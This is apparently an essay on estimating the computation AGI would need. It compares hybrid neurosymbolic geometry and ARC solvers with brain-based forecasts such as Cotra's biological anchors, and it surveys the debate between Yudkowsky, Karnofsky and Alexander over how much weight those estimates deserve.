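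Adding an estimate for the network from neuroscience to an estimate for the solver from tests does not give a hybrid system's total computation, because the number of attempts depends on both parts. A better network makes a useful suggestion sooner, which shortens the search. With a better solver, a smaller network can be enough, because the solver can finish the job from a mediocre suggestion. Even a change in the solver's speed can change which network leads to the least total computation, as some invented numbers illustrate.

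| Source of suggestions | Network cost per attempt | Attempts needed | Total if the solver costs 10 per attempt | Total if the solver costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 200 |
| Small network | 1 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,050 |
| Large network | 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,005 |

With the slow solver, the system with the large network uses the least computation, a twentieth of what guessing uses. If the solver is made 200 times faster, the system with no network uses the least. A designer can't tell from a neuron count which case applies. Something similar happened in geometry.

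### AlphaGeometry

Proving a theorem in geometry often requires adding something to the diagram that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB equal to AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One proof adds the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. The proof is routine once D is added, but there are infinitely many points one could add.

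AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), divides the work between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine runs first. It applies rules such as "if these angles are equal, those lines are parallel", and it also turns facts about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations, from which it derives more facts. It alternates between these two methods until neither finds anything new. If it still hasn't reached the conclusion, the language model suggests one extra point, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram.

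The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems. It solved 18 with human-written rules of thumb for adding points, and 25 with the language model, close to the gold medallists' average of 25.9. The language model has 151 million connection strengths, about a seventh of Byrnes's figure for the synapses in a honey bee.

*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaGeometry needs 246 processor cores and four Nvidia V100 graphics processors to finish each problem within 90 minutes. The V100, the $10,000 component in Carlsmith's comparison, has a top speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Four of them have a combined top speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 40% of his central estimate for the whole brain. Someone who had seen only this system might have concluded that olympiad geometry takes a large part of a brain's computing power.

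Most of that computation went on search. AlphaGeometry keeps up to 512 partly completed diagrams at a time and generates 32 suggestions for each, so it can have more than 16,000 new diagrams to consider in each of up to 16 rounds. When Trinh and colleagues cut the 512 to 8, the system still solved 21 problems, so the last four took a search up to 64 times as wide. It also solved 21 with the full search but only a fifth of the training data. Training compute and running compute can evidently substitute for each other to some extent, which makes it even harder to give one figure for what the task requires.

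### The same problems on a laptop

Three months later, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a laptop could solve 21 of the 30 problems without a neural network.

They used an algebraic method that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. It gives every point coordinates and turns each statement about the diagram into a polynomial equation. For example, the line from (0, 0) to (*a*, *b*) is perpendicular to the line from (0, 0) to (*c*, *d*) when *ac* + *bd* = 0. The program then eliminates variables step by step to check whether the conclusion's equation follows from the others. It doesn't have to guess which point to add, but people usually can't follow the proof.

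Wu's method alone solved 15 problems, 14 of them within five seconds and the other in three minutes. Sinha and colleagues then ran it alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine for up to five minutes per problem, stopping when either succeeded. That brought the total to 21, a little below the silver medallists' average of 22.9. Combining Wu's method with the full AlphaGeometry gave 27, because Wu's method could solve two problems that AlphaGeometry could not.

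The laptop's processor can reach perhaps 10¹² FLOP/s, a few hundred times less than four V100s, and it had an eighteenth of the time. Its score of 21 equals the one AlphaGeometry got with the narrow search, and it used a tiny fraction of the computation that the larger machine used to reach 25.

Memory limited Wu's method on the laptop more than processor speed did. The method either finished almost immediately or used up all 16 gigabytes of memory within five minutes, because the polynomials can become enormous.

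Trinh and colleagues had reported that the same method solved only 10 problems, although they allowed it 48 hours for each. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with the same software, JGEX, after translating the problems into its format by hand, even though they couldn't translate four of them. Since two teams got such different results from the same method and program, a single published figure for how much computation a method needs may be unreliable.

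### Faster engines and larger networks

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that choosing points at random was nearly good enough. AlphaGeometry's designers had trained a network to choose them because guessing seemed hopeless. Duan's team rewrote the symbolic engine, cutting its average time per problem from 43 seconds to 1.75, and had it add points at random. It solved 25 problems in an hour and a half on 64 ordinary processor cores.

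Their full system, HAGeo, makes better guesses by calculating the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looking for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. Points like these are often useful in a proof. HAGeo adds a few of them, runs the engine, and if that fails, tries again with a different selection, up to 4,096 times. It solved 28 problems, still without a neural network. Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line, so they count its score as 24.

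On a harder set of 409 problems, the rule of thumb helped more than a fourfold increase in attempts did. With 2,048 attempts per problem, random points solved 204 problems and HAGeo's coincidences solved 263. Four times as many attempts with random points solved only 218. AlphaGeometry solved 177, but that comparison is unfair to it because the researchers had to shrink its search to fit their machine.

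The network can still be worth having, because the possibilities multiply with every step of a search. If there are 1,000 plausible points at each step, a proof that needs three of them could take a billion guesses. For this reason, *GenesisGeo* (2025), a report on another hybrid, describes purely symbolic search as inefficient when the possible additions multiply. HAGeo solved only 2 of the 22 hardest problems in the set of 409, even with 8,192 attempts at each.

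Neural networks contributed more in TongGeometry, a system by Zhang and colleagues. It has one language model that suggests points and another that estimates how many steps remain. Its engine alone solved 18 of the 30 IMO problems, and the first language model brought the total to 28. The second added the last two, which were the hardest. TongGeometry took at most 38 minutes per problem on 32 processor cores and a single RTX 4090, the graphics card in the gaming PC that Byrnes thinks could probably run an AGI. The computation needed to prepare the system did not fall in the same way. Zhang and colleagues used 10,368 cores for 30 days to generate problems and proofs. That is about 7.5 million core-hours, compared with 7.2 million for AlphaGeometry's training data.

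*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind improved both the engine and the language model. The new engine is more than 300 times faster than the original, and several larger language models based on Google's Gemini replace the small one. The language models also receive the engine's earlier deductions as input, so their computation now depends on what the engine has done. DeepMind used these gains to solve harder problems rather than to reduce the hardware needed. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems, and 42 of a fuller set of 50 that covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024.

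Even these larger networks rarely found the right point on the first try. Of the 26 problems that needed one, a language model solved 2 when limited to its best guess and 9 when allowed 32 varied guesses. The other 17 required a proper search.

In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried a bigger network with much less training on geometry. Their engine by itself solved 16 of the 30 problems. Using a general-purpose model, either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, to suggest points raised the total by only one. A model with 7 billion connection strengths, which they trained further on 100,000 geometry problems, raised the total to 22. AlphaGeometry's network is almost 50 times smaller and did better, so the size of a network is a poor guide to how much search it saves. Li and colleagues' own training run used orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaGeometry, as they say, but they started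 from a model that another team had already trained on a great deal of mathematics.

| System | Year | Network | Hardware for one problem | Engine alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 2024 | 151 million connection strengths | 246 cores, four V100s | 14 | 25 (or 24) |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | 2024 | none | laptop | 14 | 21 |
| TongGeometry | 2024 | two language models | 32 cores, one RTX 4090 | 18 | 30 |
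| AlphaGeometry 2 | 2025 | several models based on Gemini | Google TPUv4 chips, total not given | 15 | 30 |
| HAGeo | 2025 | none | 64 cores | 15 | 28 |
| Euclid-Omni | 2026 | 7 billion connection strengths | not given | 16 | 22 |

The column for the engine alone rises only from 14 to 18, while the last column rises from 21 to 30. The engines were also getting faster, which the engine-only column doesn't show. But extra speed doesn't help until something gives the engine new points to try, because without them it only reaches the same dead ends sooner.

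An engine's abilities also can't be predicted by adding up those of its components. When Li and colleagues tested their engine on 30 problems, it solved none with only its rules, none with only its algebra, and 16 with both.

Later work has moved towards larger networks. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a language model with 32 billion connection strengths solved 44 of the 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, after training on only 13,000 examples. So within two years, people had reached or approached gold-medal level both with a large network and without any network. A brain-based estimate would not have shown that both approaches were possible, or which one needed less computation.

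### The ARC puzzles

Unlike geometry problems, where the rules are given, the ARC puzzles test whether a program can find the rule for itself. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced them in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same transformation, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the program has to apply it to a new grid.

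The first successful programs were symbolic. Johan Sonder Wind won a 2020 contest with a program that searched through combinations of grid operations he had written by hand, such as cropping, mirroring and recolouring. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, running on ordinary processors and using a few cents' worth of computing per puzzle.

Five years later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau went to the other extreme in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million connection strengths, and it corrects its answer by running it through the same network again and again. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, found that it scored 40% at a cost of about $2 a puzzle.

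Other researchers had large language models write programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example grids and kept those that gave the right output. This solved about half of a public set. Eric Pang's 2025 system also saved useful programs and reused them on later puzzles, which left the model with fewer possibilities to try. It scored 77% on a hidden set, for a few dollars a puzzle.

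| Approach | Year | Score on the original puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through hand-written operations | 2020 | about 20% | a few cents |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 2025 | 40% | about $2 |
| Language model that writes and saves programs | 2025 | 77% | a few dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

In the last row, a general-purpose language model outperformed the specialised hybrids and cost less. The hidden sets were not identical, and dollar costs depend on prices as well as the number of operations, but these differences do not easily explain the result. The better network made the program search unnecessary for many problems, the reverse of what happened in geometry, where a faster engine often removed the need for the network.

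The Foundation has since made the test harder twice. On ARC-AGI-2, which has more complicated puzzles of the same kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best model scored less than 1% when the test came out in March, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

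That last number depended on the software around the model. With different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The network was the same in both tests, so no one could have predicted the difference from an estimate of the network's computation.

### Is a language model with tools a hybrid?

Frontier language models now routinely write a program, run it and continue from the result. They can also call an equation solver or a proof checker. In all these cases the system is a hybrid, because a neural network and a symbolic component share the work.

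In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Gary Marcus argued that AI companies had adopted, without admitting it, the neurosymbolic approach he had long recommended. He noted that some leading models did much better on hard tests when they could run code. A code interpreter is clearly symbolic, since it manipulates explicit statements by fixed rules. Marcus thinks people are wrong to credit AI's success to larger networks alone.

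One could reply that the network still performs most of the task, since it reads the question, chooses to use a program, writes the program and interprets the output. Chervonyi and colleagues at DeepMind found some support for this: their language models could often write full geometry proofs as well as suggest points. They took this as a sign that such models might eventually manage without a symbolic engine.

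In a hybrid system, the neural network usually does most of the computation. Suppose a model uses 100 billion connection strengths for each token it writes, at about 2 FLOP per connection. Writing a 1,000-token program then takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Running that program for one second on one processor core might take 10¹⁰ operations, 20,000 times less. But if the model sends a hard scheduling problem to a solver that runs for 24 hours on 64 cores, the solver uses about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, hundreds of times more than the network.

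Neither share shows how much the symbolic part matters. A person who uses a calculator for one second during an hour's work may still have depended on it for the right answer. Measuring the symbolic part's contribution requires removing it and seeing how much more computation the network then needs, if it can do the task at all.

Part of the disagreement is only about labels. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that neural networks, including large language models, are a poor basis for AGI. He describes the first AlphaGo as a hybrid of a neural network and tree search, but his family tree of AI systems puts modern game-playing programs on a neural branch with no symbolic ancestors. Tree search is one of the oldest symbolic methods, so one could equally put these programs on a symbolic branch. For estimating hardware, it is more useful to know which part of the system has to grow as tasks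 get harder, and that varies from task to task.

Marcus's argument weakens one use of brain-based estimates. If the leading systems already hand some of their work to ordinary software, comparing the size of their networks with the brain leaves out something that affects what they can do. The argument doesn't show that hybrids need less hardware than the brain, because their networks have also been growing.

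### From geometry to general systems

The geometry results are the clearest evidence that a hybrid can replace a lot of computation with a better method. HAGeo solved 28 problems without a neural network. But every system in the table, including HAGeo, started from problems that someone had already translated into a formal language.

Translating problems into the form these systems need is hard. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert problems for their set of 409. Only about half could be converted, and fewer than a fifth came out right automatically, so people had to correct the rest. Gemini did better for Chervonyi and colleagues, translating 33 of 44 IMO problems. The hardware figures don't include any of this work. A general system that had to read each problem for itself would need a capable language model to translate it for the efficient engine, and that model might well use more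 computation than the rest of the system.

This is the obstacle that Cyc ran into, and large language models have clearly reduced it. But some problems can't be stated in the formal language, however well the network processes them. AlphaGeometry's language could express 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, leaving out those in combinatorial geometry, and AlphaGeometry 2's could express 88%. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that works in Lean, a broader language meant for all of mathematics. Even so, Lean's library lacked so many basic concepts of olympiad geometry that many of the problems were impractical to state, and DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO.

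Trinh and colleagues think their approach could extend to other fields. They say each field would need a formal way to describe its objects, a way to generate random problems, an engine that can draw conclusions, and a way to trace each conclusion back to what it depends on. They expect all four to take serious engineering. This seems feasible for inequalities, but it is hard to say what rules an engine would use to decide whether a business plan is sound.

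A general hybrid might therefore have efficient engines for a few subjects and rely on its network for the rest. Its running compute would depend on the hardest task left to the network, so a very efficient geometry engine would do little to reduce it. Alternatively, a network could learn to write a suitable engine for each new subject, as Pang's system did on a small scale when it saved its programs. This might reduce compute across many more subjects.

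No one has measured which of these is closer to the truth. Doing so would require testing networks of several sizes on the same broad set of tasks, with and without symbolic tools, and counting every operation, including those used to translate the tasks and write the tools. The counts in the geometry tests include only the operations performed after a person has decided what kind of problem it is.

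## How much weight the estimates deserve in a forecast when the design is unknown

Nobody has measured how much computation a general system would need, so forecasters have to decide how to use estimates of the brain's computation before they know what kind of machine will succeed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky advises them to ignore these estimates. He argues that even if Moravec estimated the brain's computation correctly, the date of AGI depends on things forecasters can't infer from facts about brains.

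### The three factors

Let H(*t*) be the computing power available in year *t*, and K(*t*) what people know by then about building minds. Let R(K) be the least computing power with which people who know that much could build an AGI. AGI becomes feasible in the first year when:

H(*t*) ≥ R(K(*t*))

Forecasters can chart H. Nobody has a good unit for K, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about R.

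Suppose hardware starts at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and grows tenfold every five years. If the best method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and never improves, AGI becomes feasible after 20 years. If better methods also cut the requirement tenfold every five years, it takes 10 years. If someone has an idea in the third year that cuts the requirement ten-thousandfold, it takes three years. I made up these numbers only to show that the same hardware trend is compatible with very different dates.

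Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the Earth will be destroyed without knowing the current minimum.

Moravec in effect replaced the requirement R(K) with a constant, the brain's figure. Yudkowsky regards that figure as one data point on how much computing power evolution needed, using methods very unlike ours. He thinks the requirement falls as knowledge accumulates, so growing computing power must eventually meet it, which lets him predict that AGI will come but not when.

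If computing power doubles every year, an error by a factor *f* in the hardware estimate shifts the forecast date by log₂ *f* years. The Moravec character in the dialogue reasonably replies that he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but that this is only ten years of hardware progress. Carlsmith's range for a brain-like program, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, covers about 13 years, which a forecaster could accept. But for an unknown design, nobody has a good reason to choose a range narrower than twelve orders of magnitude, which covers about 40 years.

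### Are operations any better than watts?

Yudkowsky argues that if comparing resources were a valid way to forecast AGI, it should work for energy as well as computation, yet nobody would forecast AGI from the brain's 20 watts. People find that forecast absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects they would find a forecast based on computation just as absurd if they knew how brains and future AGIs use it.

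But computation depends more directly on the task than energy does. The method a program uses determines how many operations a task takes, and the chip then determines how much energy each operation takes. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes gives the example of a program running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on hardware that performs 5 billion FLOP per joule, which would draw 200 kilowatts, or ten thousand times as much as a brain. A more efficient chip would reduce the power without changing the program's answers, but reducing the number of operations requires changing the program.

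Counting operations therefore removes the uncertainty about chips but not about methods, which can be even larger for a symbolic system. In the earlier example of a ten-step proof, a single rule of thumb reduced the search by a factor of 170,000. That is more than the difference in energy between Byrnes's chips and the brain, which is a factor of 10,000.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied to the analogy by listing what would make him take power use seriously as a guide to AI progress. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the reply in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Karnofsky would be interested if AI systematically improved as it used more power, if its power use was only now approaching the brain's, if machines were only now learning to see and recognise speech, and if no better measure was available. He thinks computation meets these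 conditions.

There is a good case that operations are a better guide than watts for neural networks, but symbolic systems have a much less regular record. Cyc's knowledge grew far more slowly than computing power, and Knuth's plain DPLL solver did no better on a computer twenty years newer. Whether operations are the better guide therefore depends partly on the design, which the forecaster doesn't know.

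In another of Alexander's analogies, a Victorian scientist wants to predict when people will build spaceships, and notices that the Moon already travels through space. He takes the Moon to be 350 kilometres across, which is about ten times too small. The longest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ships double in length roughly every 18 years. To match the Moon, they need to become 1,750 times longer, which takes 10.8 doublings, so he predicts spaceships in 2052.

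The Victorian scientist has chosen a quantity that is easy to chart but has little to do with the problem. Alexander thinks computation is different, because people can use more of it to make up for knowing less. With unlimited computation, they could rerun evolution until it produced something intelligent. He then has the scientist reply that a long enough ship, stood on its end, would also reach space. A forecaster needs to know how much computation it takes to replace a missing idea, which brings us back to R.

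### Did Moravec's forecast fail?

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* calls forecasting from biology a trick that never works. Its main example is Moravec, who predicts AGI for around 2010 in the dialogue. Several readers objected in the comments that this misrepresents him. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, said that Moravec had only predicted cheap human-level computing power in the 2020s. On this reading, Moravec thought serious research could begin once the hardware was available, but did not commit to how long it would take.

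Christiano traced the date to a passage about hardware. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. Christiano took the forecast for AI itself to fall between those dates, with a wide margin of error. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, found predictions in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* that personal computers would be human-equivalent within 40 years and that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50.

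Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, after watching ten years go by. But Kokotajlo's dates, 2028 and 2038, come from the 1988 book. Neither has passed, so Moravec's forecast is a poor example of a failed one. Even a correct date wouldn't show that his reasoning was right, since AGI could arrive when he predicted and still need much more or much less computing power than he thought.

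Yudkowsky also appeals to "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that every forecast puts AGI thirty years away. Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast of about 2050 fits the rule. Matthew Barnett tested it on a collection of forecasts from AI Impacts. A line through all the forecasts matched the rule poorly. When he left out predictions for after 2100, the match was better and the median forecast was 25 years away. This is a reason to suspect that forecasters settle on dates that sound sensible, but the same suspicion applies to every method of forecasting, including those that ignore the brain.

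### What evolution spent

Yudkowsky gives his imaginary Moravec a better argument than a simple comparison of brains and computers. This Moravec argues that evolution, without foresight, turned an ape's brain into a generally intelligent one that needs only about 10 trillion operations a second. Engineers can plan, so once they have that much computing power, they shouldn't find it too hard to work out what to do with it.

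In a part of the dialogue set in 1988, Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, that year's supercomputers should have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility. He thinks the first AGI could need either more hardware than a brain or less, and he sees no reason to treat those possibilities as equally likely and centre a forecast on the brain.

The argument also leaves out the computation evolution used to find the design. Ten trillion operations a second is the computing power of the finished brain, which evolution reached after hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. An engineer with the same computing power could run such a mind but would have only a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used to find one. Foresight might make up for this, but how much it helps depends on what engineers know. Open Philanthropy tried to include the computation needed for the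 search in its forecast.

### Cotra's anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the training compute needed for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI is not quite the same as AGI, though it would probably have to be about as capable as people. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

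According to Alexander's account of *Biological Anchors*, Cotra started with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raised it to 10¹⁶, guessing that engineers would use computation about a tenth as efficiently as nature does. At roughly 10 FLOP per connection strength, this gives a neural network with 10¹⁵ connection strengths. Based on trends from earlier machine learning projects, training it would take at least 10³⁰ FLOP.

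The total also depends on the "horizon", or how long the network has to act before it learns how well it did. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone who starts a company might wait ten years. Cotra considered three horizons, each requiring a thousand times more training compute than the one before.

| Anchor | Training compute in FLOP | Weight | What it assumes about the design |
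|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% | A large neural network |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% | The same |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% | The same |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | As many adjustable numbers as the genome can specify, trained like a neural network |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ before adjustment | 5% | A program that learns roughly as a child does |
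| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | A search on the scale of animal evolution |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra got the figure for evolution by multiplying the time since neurons appeared (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number of animals alive at any moment (10²⁰) and the FLOP/s of an average animal (10⁵). To simplify the calculation, she treated every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm. The figure for a lifetime is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up.

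Anchors that use training trends from neural networks get 75% of the weight. The lifetime and evolution anchors measure how much computation animals with neurons have done, though they don't require an engineer to build a neural network. None of the six anchors comes from a symbolic system, so the table doesn't indicate how much computation it would take to build one.

At 2020 prices, 10³³ FLOP would have cost about $10 quadrillion. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years, and companies to spend much more on training. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. When Alexander changed several of her weights and assumptions at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

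### Can her forecast cover other designs?

Cotra reasoned that by the time people can afford one way of building transformative AI, somebody will probably have built it that way or found a cheaper one. She didn't assume that the first transformative AI would be one of these huge neural networks. Her reasoning extends the argument from existence to cost, because if one of these networks would work, the cheapest design can't cost more than that network does.

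On that reasoning, her dates are a soft upper bound, because other designs could only make AGI come sooner. She treated them as a central estimate instead because other considerations pointed towards later dates. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when a lack of data or the need for testing could delay a project with enough computing power. She also expected it to be too pessimistic about the 2070s, because people would probably have found an entirely different route by then.

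Karnofsky thinks most of Yudkowsky's criticisms target assumptions Cotra never made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that her method has most of the specific weaknesses critics have identified, but still finds it useful for setting bounds on AI timelines.

Yudkowsky answers that even a soft upper bound holds only if the neural network works. In 2021 he suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Language models have improved far more than that, but developers have also changed how they train and run them, so nobody has tested his exact claim. He also asked what would happen to Cotra's estimates if the first AGI had a significant component that wasn't a neural network. This was a good question, since the leading language models now write and run programs as part of their work.

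Yudkowsky lets his opponents in the dialogue point out a weakness in his own position. If Cotra's estimate isn't even a rough upper bound, because her neural network might fail, how can he be sure that her dates are too late? He admits that the objection has some merit. He answers that her method reveals very little about when AGI will come, and that he has other reasons for expecting it sooner than she does.

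Karnofsky disagrees with him about how likely a new design is, which seems to me their main difference. Karnofsky considers dramatically new approaches a distinct possibility, but he wouldn't confidently expect one to dominate by 2040, because neural networks have produced most of the breakthroughs since about 2012. Someone who is confident that large neural networks can reach AGI can use Cotra's dates as a rough upper bound without knowing the final design. The dates give no upper bound to someone who thinks these networks will fail, because AGI would then depend on a new idea whose arrival Cotra did not try to date.

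### What the forecast got right and wrong

Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and thinks she was right about most of the difficult things. AI has improved mainly because companies built giant data centres, and researchers can measure better methods by how much computation they save, as she assumed. Her estimates of company spending and of how fast computation would get cheaper were also close.

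Cotra's dates were probably still about twenty years too late. Alexander relies on an analysis by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model with later data from Epoch AI. "Effective compute" is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently programs use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. The amount of computation alone grew 3.6 times a year, and efficiency tripled each year, while they had expected it to rise by about 30%.

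Alexander puts the whole distance to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to cover with growth of 3.6 times a year, but under 12 with growth of 10.7 times a year. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the AlexNet measurements by Hernandez and Brown, and wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the safety organisation Apollo Research, had argued that she was overconfident because she gave quantities such as algorithmic efficiency single values instead of ranges. He adapted her model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, and in December 2023 added that even his most aggressive forecast now looked too slow.

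The largest mistake therefore had nothing to do with the brain. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by only about three years. Alexander found that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a medium horizon, hardly changes the model's result. But this also means that what the forecast got right is weak evidence for the anchors, since quite different ones would have led to similar dates.

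In *Open Thread 422*, he later relayed a problem that does concern the brain, raised by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300 times, less efficient than the brain, using comparisons that included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of the comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed the problem, but did not withdraw his review.

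If Schneider-Joseph is right, the objection is serious, because the comparison was supposed to show how much computation people needed given what they knew in 2020, which is R(K) at one date. Comparisons with kidneys and leaves can't show that. A forecaster who used them in 2000 would have started with the same inefficiency, even though people knew less then, and expected algorithms to improve from there.

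Alexander also checked Yudkowsky's prediction that a new approach would overturn the calculations. He sees no sign of one so far, and the nearest thing is the improvement that began around 2024, when models started to use more computation while answering. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was still right to expect AGI before 2050, because he had argued that either neural networks would succeed quickly or people would find something better. So far, neural networks seem to be succeeding quickly.

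### If the missing idea is a new way to learn

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She multiplied its starting estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP by about 1,000 to allow for machines being less efficient than brains. She also ruled out very low values, because companies could already afford training runs of that size and hadn't produced transformative AI. The French AI safety centre CeSIA gives her final median for this anchor as about 10²⁸ FLOP.

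In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes imagines that human intelligence depends on a fairly simple, undiscovered learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, such as one that infers small programs from experience. He doesn't claim to believe this, but wants to know what would follow if it were true.

If AGI needs an algorithm that nobody has invented, Cotra's reason for ruling out low values no longer holds, because companies can't use that algorithm however much computing power they have. Byrnes also rejects her factor of 1,000. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so Byrnes thinks a further penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects running the algorithm directly to take much less computation than simulating neurons that run it.

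Byrnes gives more than a 25% chance that, under these assumptions, people could train such a system for less than $10 million and industry would use it widely within ten years of the discovery. He guesses that building the software and specialised chips would take three to six years. DeepMind's AlphaStar used about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days of training, so a run ten times as large would take 140 days on similar hardware if the new algorithm could divide its work among processors as easily.

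In this scenario, the brain-based estimate affects the cost of AGI but hardly affects when it arrives, because the hardware already exists and only the idea is missing. A forecaster would do better to estimate the chance that someone finds the idea in a given year. The same would be true of a cheap symbolic design, although Byrnes's cost estimate wouldn't apply to it, because he assumes that the program learns from about as much experience as a person does.

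### A distribution centred on the brain

Forecasters who don't know the design can also keep the brain estimate but allow for a very large error. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, far above Carlsmith's central figure. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's.

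"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates a 16% chance that an AGI could do a person's work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. The estimate assumes that computers are about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and will improve by at most two. The paper then multiplies the 16% by nine other probabilities, covering new algorithms, robots, war, regulation and other factors, to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by that date.

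A rough calculation gives a figure close to the 16%. If computers end up three orders of magnitude behind the brain, AGI must need less than a thousandth of the brain's computation to be cheap enough. The chance of that is about 17% if AGI's requirement follows a bell curve centred on the brain's computation, with 80% of the area within four orders of magnitude of the centre.

Suppose we centre Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's distribution on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and change nothing else. On their figures, $25 an hour would buy about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 2043, and the chance that this is enough rises to about 79%. So a forecast can depend heavily on the brain estimate at the centre of the distribution, even when the distribution is very wide. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right to allow for large errors in both directions, but putting the brain in the middle is a substantial assumption when the design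 is unknown, and they have no measurement to support it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a brain-like AGI has a running compute requirement with a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that the logarithm of the requirement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. For an unknown symbolic design, suppose only that the requirement lies between 10¹⁰ and 10²² FLOP/s, with every order of magnitude equally likely. With hardware of *h* FLOP/s, the chance of having enough is:

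- brain-like: Φ(log₁₀ *h* − 15), where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of the given point
- unknown symbolic: (log₁₀ *h* − 10) / 12

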